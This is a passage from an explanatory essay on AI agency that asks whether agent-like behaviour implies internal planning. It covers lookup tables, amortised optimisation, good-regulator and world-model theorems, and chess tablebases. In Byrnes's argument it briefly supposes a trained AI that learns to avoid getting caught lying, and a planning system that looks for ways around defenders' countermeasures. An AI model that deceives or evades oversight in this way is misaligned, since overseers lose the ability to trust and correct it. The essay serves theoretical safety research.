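In 2019 the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant turned the upstream reply into a conjecture about agency. He proposed that if you see a program that behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture somewhere in the program, its causal history, or the process that brought it to your attention.

A giant lookup table that behaves like an agent isn't a direct counterexample to this, because perhaps the only way to find such a table is to search for it with an agent-like process. A short program that prints every possible table isn't one either, because somebody then has to pick out the right table. The third place also accounts for some lucky draws. If 16,384 people each fill in the toy table by tossing coins, on average one of them will get it right by luck alone, but a person who presents that table to us has checked it against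 the task.

Garrabrant compared the result he wanted to the idea that correlation does imply causation, in the sense that two things that reliably vary together must have some causal connection, even if neither causes the other. But he called the question badly specified, and mostly expected that nobody could define its terms in a way that made the conjecture both true and useful. For example, it would be true by definition, but not useful, if "agent-like behaviour" meant behaviour that only agent-like architecture can produce.

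A commenter tested the conjecture with the digger wasp *Sphex*. In the usual story, the female drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to inspect the burrow. If an experimenter moves the cricket a little away, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and she can repeat this dozens of times. The commenter asked whether such a wasp is not an agent, or is part of a larger agent that did its searching through generations of ancestral wasps.

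The commenter then pointed out a drawback of the second option. If a "world model" can be anything that carries information about the world, and "search" can be any process that yields information about outcomes, then getting a specific outcome will always involve search on a world model. Any process that produced the outcome can count as the agent, and whatever it favoured, such as survival, can count as its goal. Another commenter listed what agent-like behaviour requires, including information about how actions affect the world and a way to use that information to choose actions. This commenter allowed that all of it could be built in beforehand, as it is in a bacterium or a giant lookup table, and admitted that the claim was almost a tautology.

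Garrabrant replied that he did want agent-like architecture to include evolution. But he suggested there might be a spectrum, where evolution alone can't get much beyond the wasp unless it produces something that does its own optimising.

The wasp is a questionable example. Keijzer (2013) recounts in *The Sphex story* that the naturalist Henri Fabre first observed the repetition in 1879, and that Dennett and Hofstadter made the story famous as evidence of how rigid insects are. Keijzer finds that the actual results don't match the story's clear message. *The Road to Wanting*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that the wasps may be fairly flexible and have a glitch in one very specific situation. The commenter's question still applies to any creature with a fixed, useful routine that evolution produced.

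On Altair's definition, an agent has a part that predicts the outcomes of possible actions before it takes one. Evolution is not an agent in this sense, because variants live or die in the real environment, much as wrong rows drop out of the toy table, and nothing predicts which will survive. Such a creature's routine therefore has no agent in its history, and if the routine counts as agent-like behaviour, the conjecture is false. Loosening the definition to include evolution saves the conjecture, but then finding an "agent" in the history of a behaviour tells us very little about what produced it.

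Garrabrant's spectrum looks like the best answer, because it replaces a yes-or-no question with one about how far selection can go without first producing a planner. The human case fits, since we reached our most impressive achievements through brains that plan, but it is only one example, and nobody has stated the idea precisely. Also, if minds come from earlier minds, the first mind must have come from something else. One commenter under *GAZP vs. GLUT* observes that life began by something like luck, and that evolution, which has no mind, eventually produced consciousness. Yudkowsky concludes only that tracing talk about consciousness back to its source *generally* leads to consciousness.

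### Plans without a planner

Whether the planning happens upstream or inside the system matters when the system encounters something unexpected. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that a lookup system given an unfamiliar input or a new goal can do little more than interpolate naively, for example by using the action from a similar row.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents in a way that captures this difference. Roughly, an agent is something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Suppose somebody rewires the toy task so that action 1 registers as 0 and action 0 as 1. The finished table still lists the same actions, which are now wrong on every row, so the table alone fails the test. But if the person who wrote the table had known about the rewiring beforehand, they would have entered the opposite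 actions, so the writer and the table together pass. By the same reasoning, evolution and the wasp together might pass too, since a different environment would have favoured a different routine.

A table can still be dangerous. In the example of the computer that waits 24 hours and then takes over machines across the internet, somebody wrote the exploit. The computer carries out that author's plan rather than one of its own, and it can do so after the author has died or lost interest. If the author expected defenders to patch the flaw, the stored instructions can include a second exploit for when they do. How resourceful the computer appears depends entirely on how much the author foresaw.

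Defenders can permanently stop a fixed lookup table with any countermeasure its author failed to anticipate, whereas a system that plans while it operates can look for a way around the countermeasure. Defenders also need to know whether the author is still updating the table. An author who replaces it every week can adapt it to anything that happens, with a week's delay.

### Amortised and direct optimisation

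Machine learning researchers have names for these two ways of getting a good action. Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, calls it *direct optimisation* when a system works out the best response to a situation at the moment it arises. A chess program that searches through possible continuations before each move is the standard example. In terms of actions, the system solves a new problem

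$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a \, U(x, a)$$

for every situation $x$, where $U$ scores how good action $a$ would be there.

In *amortised optimisation*, a system learns from a set of situations $x_i$ paired with good solutions $a_i$. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a function $f_\theta$, usually a neural network, until its outputs are close to those solutions:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i), a_i\big)$$

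Here $L$ measures the error. When a new situation comes up, the system evaluates $f_{\theta^*}(x)$, which takes little computation. This is called amortization, after the accounting term for spreading a cost over time, because the heavy computation is done once and serves all the later uses.

A lookup table is an extreme case of amortisation. Suppose a multiplication takes one unit of effort and a lookup takes a tenth of a unit. Filling in a table with 10,000 products takes 10,000 units and each use saves 0.9, so it takes about 11,100 uses to recover the initial effort. Yudkowsky mentions that programmers build such tables when they will reuse a function often and it has few possible inputs, and chess programmers build them for endgames. A complete table for conversation could never save as much effort as it took to fill in, because any real conversation would use only a few dozen of its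 rows. Real amortised systems instead learn from a sample and have to generalise to everything else.

Millidge argues that the two kinds of system therefore have different safety properties. Given enough computing power, a direct optimiser can act in ways very unlike its previous behaviour. It can also learn to play chess from the rules alone, while an amortised player would have to see millions of games. An amortised system's behaviour in new situations depends on how well it generalises from its data, so Millidge expects it to stay fairly close to what it did before. He concludes that amortised systems are probably safer overall, and that designing their training data matters as well as designing their reward.

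In model-free reinforcement learning, which includes most methods that train a policy without a planner, the search for reward happens during training. The finished policy repeats and generalises behaviour that earned reward in the past, without searching for more. Training can therefore push strongly towards a goal and still produce a policy that doesn't pursue that goal when it runs.

Millidge names two complications. The first is that many systems are hybrids. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, uses a learned policy to suggest moves and a search to choose among them, and people act on habit in familiar situations but plan in difficult ones. The second is that training might create a direct optimiser inside an amortised system, if searching turns out to be the best way to produce good outputs. Millidge thought this fairly hard for the networks of 2022, which pass each input through a fixed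 number of steps. But he also noted that a language model can feed its written output into later steps, and that scratch-pads and external memory exist for this purpose. This route seems the more important one, since developers now routinely have models reason at length in writing before they act, and a model that stored most of its knowledge in advance can still do new planning as it writes.

### Byrnes's argument about superintelligence

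Yudkowsky closed his 2008 post by applying the game to AI. Many people had told him that an arbitrarily generated powerful AI would be moral. He answered that they had to explain how someone had chosen such a design from a huge space of possibilities, since otherwise the good behaviour would have no source.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, uses the same reasoning to predict that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will behave badly. An imaginary optimist in the post says that ruthlessness is a very specific thing to expect and needs a positive argument, and Byrnes agrees. He starts from what an ASI could do, such as found and run innovative companies for years or invent new scientific paradigms. An AI that acted at random would have essentially no chance of doing these things, so something must explain how an ASI finds the right actions. A footnote links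 this step to Follow-The-Improbability.

Byrnes claims that only two explanations work in practice. One is *consequentialism*, by which he means that the AI has something like desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. He thinks this produces ruthlessness unless programmers prevent it, which nobody yet knows how to do. For instance, a system trained to treat lying as bad may instead learn to avoid getting caught. The other explanation is *imitative learning*, in which the AI predicts what a skilled human would do and then does it. This doesn't make an AI ruthless by default, because most of the humans it imitates aren't ruthless.

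In February 2026 Byrnes attributed the abilities of language models almost entirely to imitation. He argued that this offers no lasting reassurance. Either language models will keep relying on imitation and some other kind of AI will become superintelligent instead, or developers will find a way to take language models far beyond human data. He thought both routes require the full power of consequentialism.

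One commenter objects that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language model training, so imitation may explain less than Byrnes thinks. The commenter adds that a system built on imitating humans might keep humanlike goals as it becomes more capable, and that a really good imitator would also imitate how humans invent things.

Byrnes replies by imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks whether they would develop new science and technology as humans did. He argues that they would have to select new ideas by whether they work, because errors would pile up if they kept whatever seemed right. Over the centuries, that selection would dilute the influence of the original human data. The commenter answers that humans in the same world would also select ideas by results, and that their social instincts would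 stop them from becoming ruthless.

The first step of Byrnes's argument is sound, for the same reason that the 14 bits need a source. The further claim that there are only two possible sources rests on experience with AI methods rather than on the improbability of the feats. Evolution is a third source of capable behaviour, though Byrnes could reasonably reply that nobody will build a superintelligence that way without producing a planner first.

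A bigger problem is that a system can differ from the process that produced it. According to Millidge, a search for reward during training can produce a policy that doesn't itself search, just as a planner can produce a lookup table. An AI produced by a consequentialist process therefore isn't necessarily a consequentialist. The sealed box partly avoids this problem because selection continues for as long as the system runs. This makes Byrnes's argument much stronger for AI systems that keep learning from results while they operate than for ones whose training has ended. Even for systems that keep learning, Byrnes still has to show that selection by results would erode any humanlike restraint they started with, and the commenter's comparison with humans remains a serious objection to that claim.

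## What can be proved from behaviour and a limit on size

People who use an AI system usually can't trace where its answers came from, but they can watch what it does, and they often know roughly how big it is, since a trained model is a file of a certain length. Any finite record of good behaviour could come from a lookup table, unless the record is too long for the system to have stored. Several researchers have tried to turn this observation into theorems about what is inside the system.

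### A programme without a theorem

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth says he would like somebody to prove that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. Another researcher, Thomas Kwa, had offered $5,000 to anyone who stated such a theorem precisely and proved it before Wentworth did. Wentworth wrote the post partly to explain which answers wouldn't count. One is a proof that a system is *equivalent* to one with a model, because equivalence is a fact about behaviour. Another is a theorem about worlds in which the agent can see everything, since the real world has hidden parts.

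Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* turns the question into a procedure:

1. Choose a class of environments, and a class of policies that includes tables, planners and whatever lies between them.
2. Run every policy in every environment for $T$ steps and score the results.
3. Discard the policies that fall short of the ideal score by more than $\varepsilon$.
4. Discard the policies whose description is longer than $L$ bits.
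5. Ask how much agent structure the remaining policies must have.

Suppose $A(\pi)$ measures the agent structure of a policy $\pi$, perhaps with 0 for a lookup table and 1 for an ideal agent. Altair wants a function $f$ such that

$$A(\pi) \geq f(L, T, \varepsilon)$$

for every policy that survives. This is trivially true if $f$ is always 0, so he hopes for one that rises towards 1 as the runs get longer and the limits on error and length get tighter. The length limit can't shrink for ever, though. It has to leave room for at least one real agent, or nothing that performs well will be left.

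Step 4 is meant to remove the tables. In the toy task of repeating the first observation, a table for 20 steps has 2,097,150 rows, each with a one-bit action. A limit of 1,000 bits excludes a policy that lists those rows one by one but allows the short program. The short program isn't an agent either, so the environments also have to be varied enough that simple tricks fail in some of them.

Altair also suggests excluding tables by enlarging the class of environments, because a given table may have no rows for the new situations. This only works on tables with gaps. A table with a row for every possible history up to step $T$ has an entry for any environment that uses the same observations, and some such table matches the best possible policy. Only a longer run or a limit on size can exclude that table.

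This is only a plan for finding a theorem, because Altair has not yet defined most of the objects in it, including agent structure.

### How many right answers rule out a table

Harwood proved a small result of this kind in 2025. He assumes that we know the length of the program inside a black box, and that the box has answered many questions correctly. He then asks how many correct answers it takes to show that the program isn't a lookup table.

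He counts a program as a lookup table if it stores a code for every input and every output, and answers by searching for the input. The codes can be much shorter than the strings they stand for. But the program must be able to detect where one code ends and the next begins, which limits how short the codes can be.

Suppose the table has $m$ entries, half of them inputs and half outputs. Code $i$ is $l_i$ bits long and appears $n_i$ times, so the table takes up $\sum_i n_i l_i$ bits. A standard result, the Kraft–McMillan inequality, says that the codes can be told apart only if

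$$\sum_i 2^{-l_i} \leq 1.$$

A short code uses up a lot of this allowance, so they can't all be short. Harwood minimises the size of the table subject to the inequality. The best length turns out to be $l_i = \log_2(m/n_i)$, which gives the shortest codes to the commonest entries. The smallest possible table therefore has

$$L_{\min} = \sum_i n_i \log_2 \frac{m}{n_i} = m\,H(P)$$

bits. Here $P$ is the distribution of entries in the table, and $H(P)$ is its entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify an entry picked at random. A real table would be longer, because it also needs instructions for decoding and searching.

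In Harwood's example, the box seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of each string it receives, and its program is $10^6$ bits long. If no string appears twice, every $n_i$ is 1 and the formula becomes $m \log_2 m = 10^6$, which gives $m \approx 63,000$. Half of those entries are inputs, so about 31,500 correct answers are too many for a table that fits in the program. For a program of 40 gigabytes, the same formula gives about 4.8 billion correct answers.

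Harwood calls this a very weak selection theorem. Ruling out a table doesn't show that the box computes the function we have in mind, because it might compute a different one that gives the same outputs on every input we tested.

### Tables that don't store the questions

The bound also depends heavily on how Harwood defines a table. Much of the space goes on storing the inputs, which many real tables don't do. An array stores only the outputs, in a fixed order, and the input determines which position to read.

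If we list the toy task's 14 histories in order of length (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11 and so on), the actions are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. The history 10 is fifth in the list, so the program responds to it by reading the fifth action, which is 1. Storing the actions as an array takes 14 bits, plus a short rule for finding a history's position. Harwood's formula gives about 87 bits for the same 14 rows.

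The gap grows with the number of questions. Take a yes/no function for which half of the $q$ tested questions have the answer yes. The table has $m = 2q$ entries. Each question appears once, and each of the two answers appears $q/2$ times, so

$$L_{\min} = q\log_2(2q) + q\log_2 4 = q(\log_2 q + 3).$$

Setting this equal to $10^6$ gives $q \approx 53,500$. But an array needs only one bit per answer, so a program of $10^6$ bits could hold almost a million answers. To exclude arrays as well, a tester needs nearly 19 times as many correct answers.

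An array seems to require questions that come in a convenient order, but there is a way round this. A commenter on Harwood's post asked what happens if the program first applies a hash function, which scrambles each input into a number. Suppose the scrambled question tells the program which stored bits to add up, and the program answers 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. Here is a case with three questions:

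| Question | Stored bits it adds up | Answer needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | first and second | 1 |
| B | second and third | 0 |
| C | third | 1 |

Question C requires the third bit to be 1. Question B then requires the second to be 1, and question A requires the first to be 0. The program stores 011 and answers all three correctly. A million questions give a million such equations, and if the hash function scatters the questions well, a few bits more than a million will almost certainly be enough to satisfy them all.

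This program isn't a lookup table by Harwood's definition, because the second bit helps to answer both A and B, so nobody can point to the row for question A. But the program has plainly memorised its answers, and its response to any other question is arbitrary. Harwood conceded in the discussion that anyone who wants to rule out tables *anywhere* in a program is limited by the number of different outputs, which is two for a yes/no function.

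Counting programs gives a sturdier argument that doesn't require defining a table. There are fewer than $2^{L+1}$ programs of at most $L$ bits, and $2^q$ ways to answer $q$ yes/no questions. Suppose somebody chose the correct answers to 1,000,100 such questions by tossing coins. The chance that even one program of at most $10^6$ bits would get them all right is below $2^{-99}$. So if a program of that size gets them all right, the answers almost certainly follow a pattern that the program exploits. This holds for every program within the size limit, including those that use arrays or hashing.

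A similar count can bound a program's error rate on inputs outside the test. A program that is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs has a $0.99^q$ chance of passing $q$ random tests. Training can search through many programs for one that passes, but fewer than $2^{1,000,001}$ programs have at most $10^6$ bits. After about 69 million random tests, the chance that even one program of this size with an error rate of 1 per cent or more has passed them all is below 1 in 1,000.

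This guarantee covers untested inputs, but only those drawn in the same way as the test inputs. It doesn't cover the mazes in which the doors have changed colour, and those unfamiliar cases worry safety researchers most.

### Is computing just good compression?

Several commenters doubted that there is a sharp line between looking up and computing. One asked about a program that simplifies its input before consulting a table. Harwood gave the example of a program that squares the last digit of a whole number by finding the digit and then looking up its square in a list of ten. He counts this as computing the function, because the program has a fixed length and is right for every whole number. Finding the last digit captures something important about the function, even though the rest is lookup.

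Another commenter argued that computing a function is, for most practical purposes, just a very good way of compressing its table, and saw no reason to care which program is which if two programs agree on every input. Harwood replied that a table and a program that computes the function usually can't agree on every input, because a table must get some inputs wrong when there are more possible inputs than it could store. The commenter accepted this, but thought that knowing which algorithm a program uses is nearly always more useful than knowing whether it is a table.

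The commenter seems right about that, so a length limit leaves open what structure a policy will have. Altair expects a short policy that reproduces a good table to take its structure from the compression. But a compressor will use any regularity it can find. For the toy task, the shortest description is a one-bit memory. For some harder task, it might be a planner or a large bundle of unrelated rules. Nobody has shown which regularities have to lead to planning.

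A limit on description length also does not restrict how much memory a program uses once it starts. A short program could apply the rule to fill in all 2,097,150 rows of the 20-step toy table, then delete the rule and answer by lookup. This program would meet any reasonable limit on length, so excluding it requires a limit on working memory too.

### Block's Objection 8

Block considered a limit of this sort in 1981, as Objection 8 to his argument. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avoid exponential explosion, in which each extra step of a problem multiplies the work by, say, ten. AI researchers could therefore amend the behavioural definition of intelligence by adding that the capacity to respond sensibly must avoid such an explosion. Block credits the objection to Dennett, who raised it at a conference in Cincinnati in 1978 and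 told Block that he held the amended view himself.

Block says that the amendment concedes his own position, and he also asks what "averting" the explosion means. If it means *postponing* the explosion for long enough, a machine with enough storage for the test might still count as intelligent. If it means *avoiding* the explosion altogether, human beings might not count as intelligent. Like many AI programs, our brains may well use methods that would become hopeless on larger problems but work for us because the problems we face are small enough.

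This is a good reply to a definition, but a much weaker objection to using size as evidence. A limit of $10^6$ bits is a fixed amount and doesn't restrict how fast requirements may grow, so it doesn't disqualify a brain or a program for using methods that would fail on problems it never meets. The limit does allow lookup tables for short tasks, but it should, since people can build those.

Block also complains that the amendment is ad hoc and that further counterexamples will turn up. One is a robot containing a tiny person who reads only Chinese and works from a manual that describes your psychology. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the person deduces from the manual that you would make the noise "Heraclitus" and has the robot make it, but understands neither the question nor the answer. This robot could be compact, so a limit on size does not exclude it. It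 may be a problem for a theory of understanding, but it is less of a problem for Altair's question, because a full working model of your psychology would presumably include the parts that predict outcomes and compare plans.

### Aaronson and the cost of conversation

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also considers efficiency in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He distinguishes whether a machine that passed Turing's test would have a mind from whether anyone could build such a machine, and his argument concerns the second question. He is responding to Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human mathematicians can do things no computer can.

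Aaronson generously assumes that two people exchange at most $10^{20}$ bits before one is satisfied that the other is conscious. A table of every such exchange would be absurdly large but finite, and a computer can in principle work from any finite table. So if there is a fundamental obstacle to a computer passing the test, it must lie in the resources required. Aaronson suggests that Penrose *could* have claimed that every program that passes needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the test, which would make the giant table more or less the best possible program.

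In 2011 Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for that claim, and no prospect of proving it even if it were true. A proof would have to show that no program, however clever, could work with less, and mathematicians still can't do this for much better-defined problems, such as P versus NP. Language models have since made the claim very hard to believe, because models that fit on ordinary disks can hold long conversations.

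Aaronson also discusses a popular reply to Searle's Chinese room. According to this reply, a giant table wouldn't understand anything, but a *compact* program with the same behaviour would be different. To explain its small size, we would have to suppose that it contains representations of abstract concepts and abilities to learn and reason. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting because it would mean that the difference between polynomial and exponential growth determines which systems have minds, but he is reluctant to endorse it.

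*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) argues that a huge table only shows how memory can replace computation. That is true, but it doesn't explain what a program must contain when there isn't enough memory for such a table.

The reply to Searle is plausible as a guess at the best explanation, but as a proof it has the same gap as Penrose's case. A proof would have to show that every program without concepts and reasoning is too large or too slow. We can show this for complete tables by counting rows, but for other such programs we would need the kind of lower bound that complexity theorists don't know how to prove.

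### Good regulators

Other research examines whether a system must contain information about its environment to control that environment. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed to prove that making a model is necessary. People often cite this result, the good regulator theorem, as though it showed that successful control requires a world model.

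In the theorem, a regulator responds to a system's state $S$ with an action $R$, and $S$ and $R$ together determine an outcome $Z$. The goal is to make $Z$ as predictable as possible by minimising its entropy. Conant and Ashby show that a regulator that does this perfectly, and doesn't randomise needlessly, always takes the same action in the same state. They call such a regulator a model of the system.

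In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) objects that this notion of a model is rather silly. A regulator that outputs a copy of the state would qualify. So would a table that pairs each state with an action, because the theorem proves only that the action depends on the state in a consistent way.

The original proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state perfectly. Wentworth and Harwood both relax this assumption, so that the regulator sees only some evidence $X$ about the state. Wentworth's regulator maximises expected utility, while Harwood's, in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), minimises entropy. The entropy case is harder because the regulator can't choose its action for each piece of evidence separately. Two actions that each give a predictable outcome can give an unpredictable mixture when those outcomes differ.

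In both versions, the best regulator with no needless complexity takes the same action whenever two pieces of evidence imply the same probabilities for the state, $P(S \mid X)$. It therefore behaves *as if* it worked out those probabilities and then forgot the evidence. Harwood says that this result describes the regulator's behaviour and doesn't show what is inside it. A lookup table behaves this way if rows whose evidence implies the same probabilities list the same action. In some settings the best regulator takes one action regardless of the evidence.

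Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that these theorems define an internal model so loosely that systems without one qualify. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, prove the stronger-sounding result that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having a model. But the model is part of the observer's interpretation, so we can't use the result to determine whether the system is a lookup table.

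### When memory is scarce

Wentworth gets closer to a result about structure by adding a limit on memory. In his improved version, the regulator first receives the evidence $X$ and keeps only a summary $M$ of it. Later it learns which decision it faces, and has to choose well using only $M$ and the new information. The summary must be as small as possible without making any decision worse.

Here is an example. A hidden coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads three times in four or one that lands heads one time in four. The regulator sees three tosses, which can come out in eight ways. The order doesn't matter, so only the number of heads affects the probabilities:

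| Heads seen | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/28 |
| 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 27/28 |

Somebody then offers a ticket that pays $1 if the coin favours heads. If the price is always 50 cents, the regulator only has to store whether there were more heads than tails. If the price might be 10, 50 or 90 cents, each line of the table requires a different buying strategy. The summary must then distinguish all four cases, and the smallest summary that works distinguishes only those.

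Wentworth proves more generally that if the possible decisions are varied enough, the smallest adequate summary corresponds exactly to the probabilities $P(S \mid X)$. This excludes a system that looks up the complete history in a table, because it must also remember the order of the tosses. The limit on size here applies to what the system remembers instead of to its program.

This result is better than the original because its conclusion is about internal structure, but it still falls well short of showing that the regulator is an agent. In the example, the summary could be a counter that goes from 0 to 3, and a 12-row table, with one row for each combination of count and price, could determine the purchases. The counter holds everything the regulator needs to know about the coin, but nothing in the system uses it to predict the consequences of buying.

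### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

The most widely discussed recent theorem asks for competence at many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume an environment with these properties:

- It has finitely many states and at least two actions.
- The agent can see which state it is in.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities governing what each action leads to never change.

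The agent receives a goal along with its history. A simple goal is to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into a sequence, and the number of subgoals in a sequence is its *depth*. A goal can also offer several sequences, in which case the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. Richens and colleagues require that, for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible.

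Let $P$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The theorem says that, for any such agent that doesn't randomise, its choices determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ that satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.3, $n$ is 100 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth. The bound tightens as the agent handles deeper goals, so even an unreliable agent must encode accurate probabilities if it can pursue very deep goals.

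The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose it must return to state $s$ and take action $a$ ten times. It can succeed either by landing in $s'$ *at most* $r$ times or by landing there *more than* $r$ times, and its very first action commits it to one or the other. With $P = 0.3$, its chances are:

| $r$ | At most $r$ | More than $r$ | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | more than $r$ |
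| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than $r$ |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | more than $r$ |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | at most $r$ |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most $r$ |

A perfect agent switches at $r = 3$. Someone who sees only the switch can infer that $P$ lies between about 0.26 and 0.36. With a hundred trials, the switch comes at 30, which narrows the range to about 0.296 to 0.306. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two chances are close, which makes the switching point less sharp but still detectable.

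Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next step needs no such knowledge. It can be optimal even if its choices reveal nothing about the exact probabilities. They tested their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

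### Does a table that meets the conditions contain a model?

The theorem allows the agent to be a lookup table. The table would have to be keyed by the goal as well as the history, and it would have to cover histories long enough that the agent rarely ran out of entries before achieving an "eventually" goal. If the table met the standard of competence, the theorem would apply, and anyone could recover the environment's probabilities from its entries.

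To handle the ten-trial bets, for example, a policy needs a routine for returning to $s$ and taking action $a$, plus a list of first actions for $r$ from 0 to 9. If action $b$ commits it to "more than $r$" and action $a$ to "at most $r$", the list is *bbbaaaaaaa*. An observer can infer from this list that $P$ is about 0.3. By the theorem's standard, the list is part of a world model, but the policy only reads one letter at a time.

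Whether to call this a world model depends on who has to be able to use it. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of the environment's probabilities, and they count it as present if the policy determines it. They say they haven't shown that the agent uses it for anything, such as planning. The table has no world model in the stricter sense of a part that the *system* can use to predict what follows from its actions. An observer can only infer the probabilities from the table's entries, as one might infer a gambler's opinion of the horses from a list of his bets.

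Even a world with two states and two actions has 48 simple goals and 2,352 sequences of one or two of them. Allowing any choice among those sequences gives about $10^{708}$ goals, although many are different ways of writing the same one. A table with a separate row for each would be too large to build, so an agent that could really handle all of them would have to compress. But the theorem doesn't rely on this, because its proof uses only $n$ of the goals for each probability it estimates, and a policy could store its first actions for those.

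So the theorem is strong evidence that general competence requires knowledge of the environment, which undermines hopes of reaching it without learning how the world works. It is not evidence about how a system stores that knowledge. It would earn no credit under Wentworth's rules, both because its conclusion depends only on behaviour and because the agent sees the whole state.

### Results from 2026

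*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the second of those obstacles by extending the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random. An agent that randomises must still encode the probabilities, although the estimate of them is less accurate and $\delta$ must be below one half.

Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to handle far fewer goals. The number of goals in the original set grows doubly exponentially with depth, but choices between just two sequences are enough, and the number of those grows only exponentially. The error for these goals shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than the original $1/\sqrt{n}$. The theorem therefore applies to more realistic agents, but a lookup table also has fewer goals to cover.

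Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that any realistic agent is equally competent at every goal. They prove that, for any $\delta$ below 1, a suboptimal agent that chooses each action from the current state and goal alone must fail the standard on some sufficiently deep goal. The result is consistent with the earlier theorem, which fixes the depth in advance, but it suggests that a guarantee covering every goal is the wrong thing to ask for.

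They propose certifying one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on $P$, the error in that one estimate is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}P(1-P).$$

For the same values as before ($P = 0.3$, $n = 100$, $\delta = 0.1$), this gives about 0.03 instead of 0.07. The certificate lets someone say that an agent understands the step it must get right, such as logging in to a website, without claiming that it understands everything else. But the procedure takes the true value of $P$ as an input, so it can only check an agent's knowledge of an environment we already understand. A table with the right entries for those goals would also earn the certificate.

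### The missing planner

None of these theorems says anything about search or about a representation of goals inside the system. In the comments below *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Alex Flint gives a reason to think that even the separation between modelling and planning may be hard to prove. He describes an agent that starts with some plan and then repeats three steps:

1. Generate a batch of possible world models.
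2. Score each one by how well it fits the evidence.
3. Adjust the plan slightly to do better in each of those worlds, giving more weight to the ones that scored well.

In the long run, this agent should reach the same plan as one that works out what the world is like before planning. But it never stores its overall view of the world anywhere, so someone reading its code could have trouble telling the model from the planner. Flint argues that for every tidy agent there is a tangled one like this. If so, no theorem can show that the best-performing agents are always tidy.

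His example still uses models, constantly generating and scoring them. It is a problem for Wentworth's strict version of agent-like structure, but much less of one for Dovetail's more permissive version.

Flint also says that the tangled version generally needs more computation, and that it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to keep the parts separate. He describes a computer that sends out simple robots each day and copies the ones that collect the most. To speed this up, engineers could train a model to predict how well a design will do, then search for designs that it rates highly. Unlike the slower system, the faster one has an obvious world model and search process. Flint suspects that human engineers just happen to have settled on this architecture. If he is wrong, a limit on computing time might do more than a limit on length to give a system the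 structure of an agent.

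## Tables and stored policies that have been built

People have built lookup tables that play better than any human, but only in domains small enough for a table to cover. The best examples are chess endgame tablebases, which store the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. In robotics and chess, developers have also trained neural networks that act well without visible planning, and researchers have studied whether these networks retrieve stored answers or compute new ones.

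### Working backwards from checkmate

A tablebase entry records whether the player to move will win, draw or lose, and usually how far away the end is. Programmers fill in the entries by *retrograde analysis*, which starts at the end of the game:

1. List every legal arrangement of a chosen set of pieces, with each side to move. For king and queen against king there are at most 37,200 arrangements, leaving out rotations and mirror images.
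2. Mark every position where the player to move is in checkmate as lost.
3. Mark a position as won if at least one legal move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
4. Mark a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no more positions get a mark.
6. Call everything that remains a draw.

Here is a small piece of the table for king and queen against king. Distances count single moves by either player.

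| White king | White queen | Black king | To move | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c6 | d7 | d8 | Black | Checkmate |
| c6 | b7 | b8 | Black | Checkmate |
| c6 | h7 | d8 | White | Wins in 1 |
| c6 | h7 | b8 | White | Wins in 1 |
| c6 | h7 | c8 | Black | Loses in 2 |
| b5 | h7 | c8 | White | Wins in 3 |

In the fifth row, Black has only two legal moves, which lead to the positions in the third and fourth rows. White wins from both, so Black loses. In the last row, White wins by moving the king to c6.

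In chess, a capture or a pawn promotion changes the set of pieces, so programmers must first finish the tables that such moves lead to. They completed the seven-piece tables in 2018. These cover about $4.2 \times 10^{14}$ positions, and the most compact version is compressed to 18.4 terabytes, or about a third of a bit per position.

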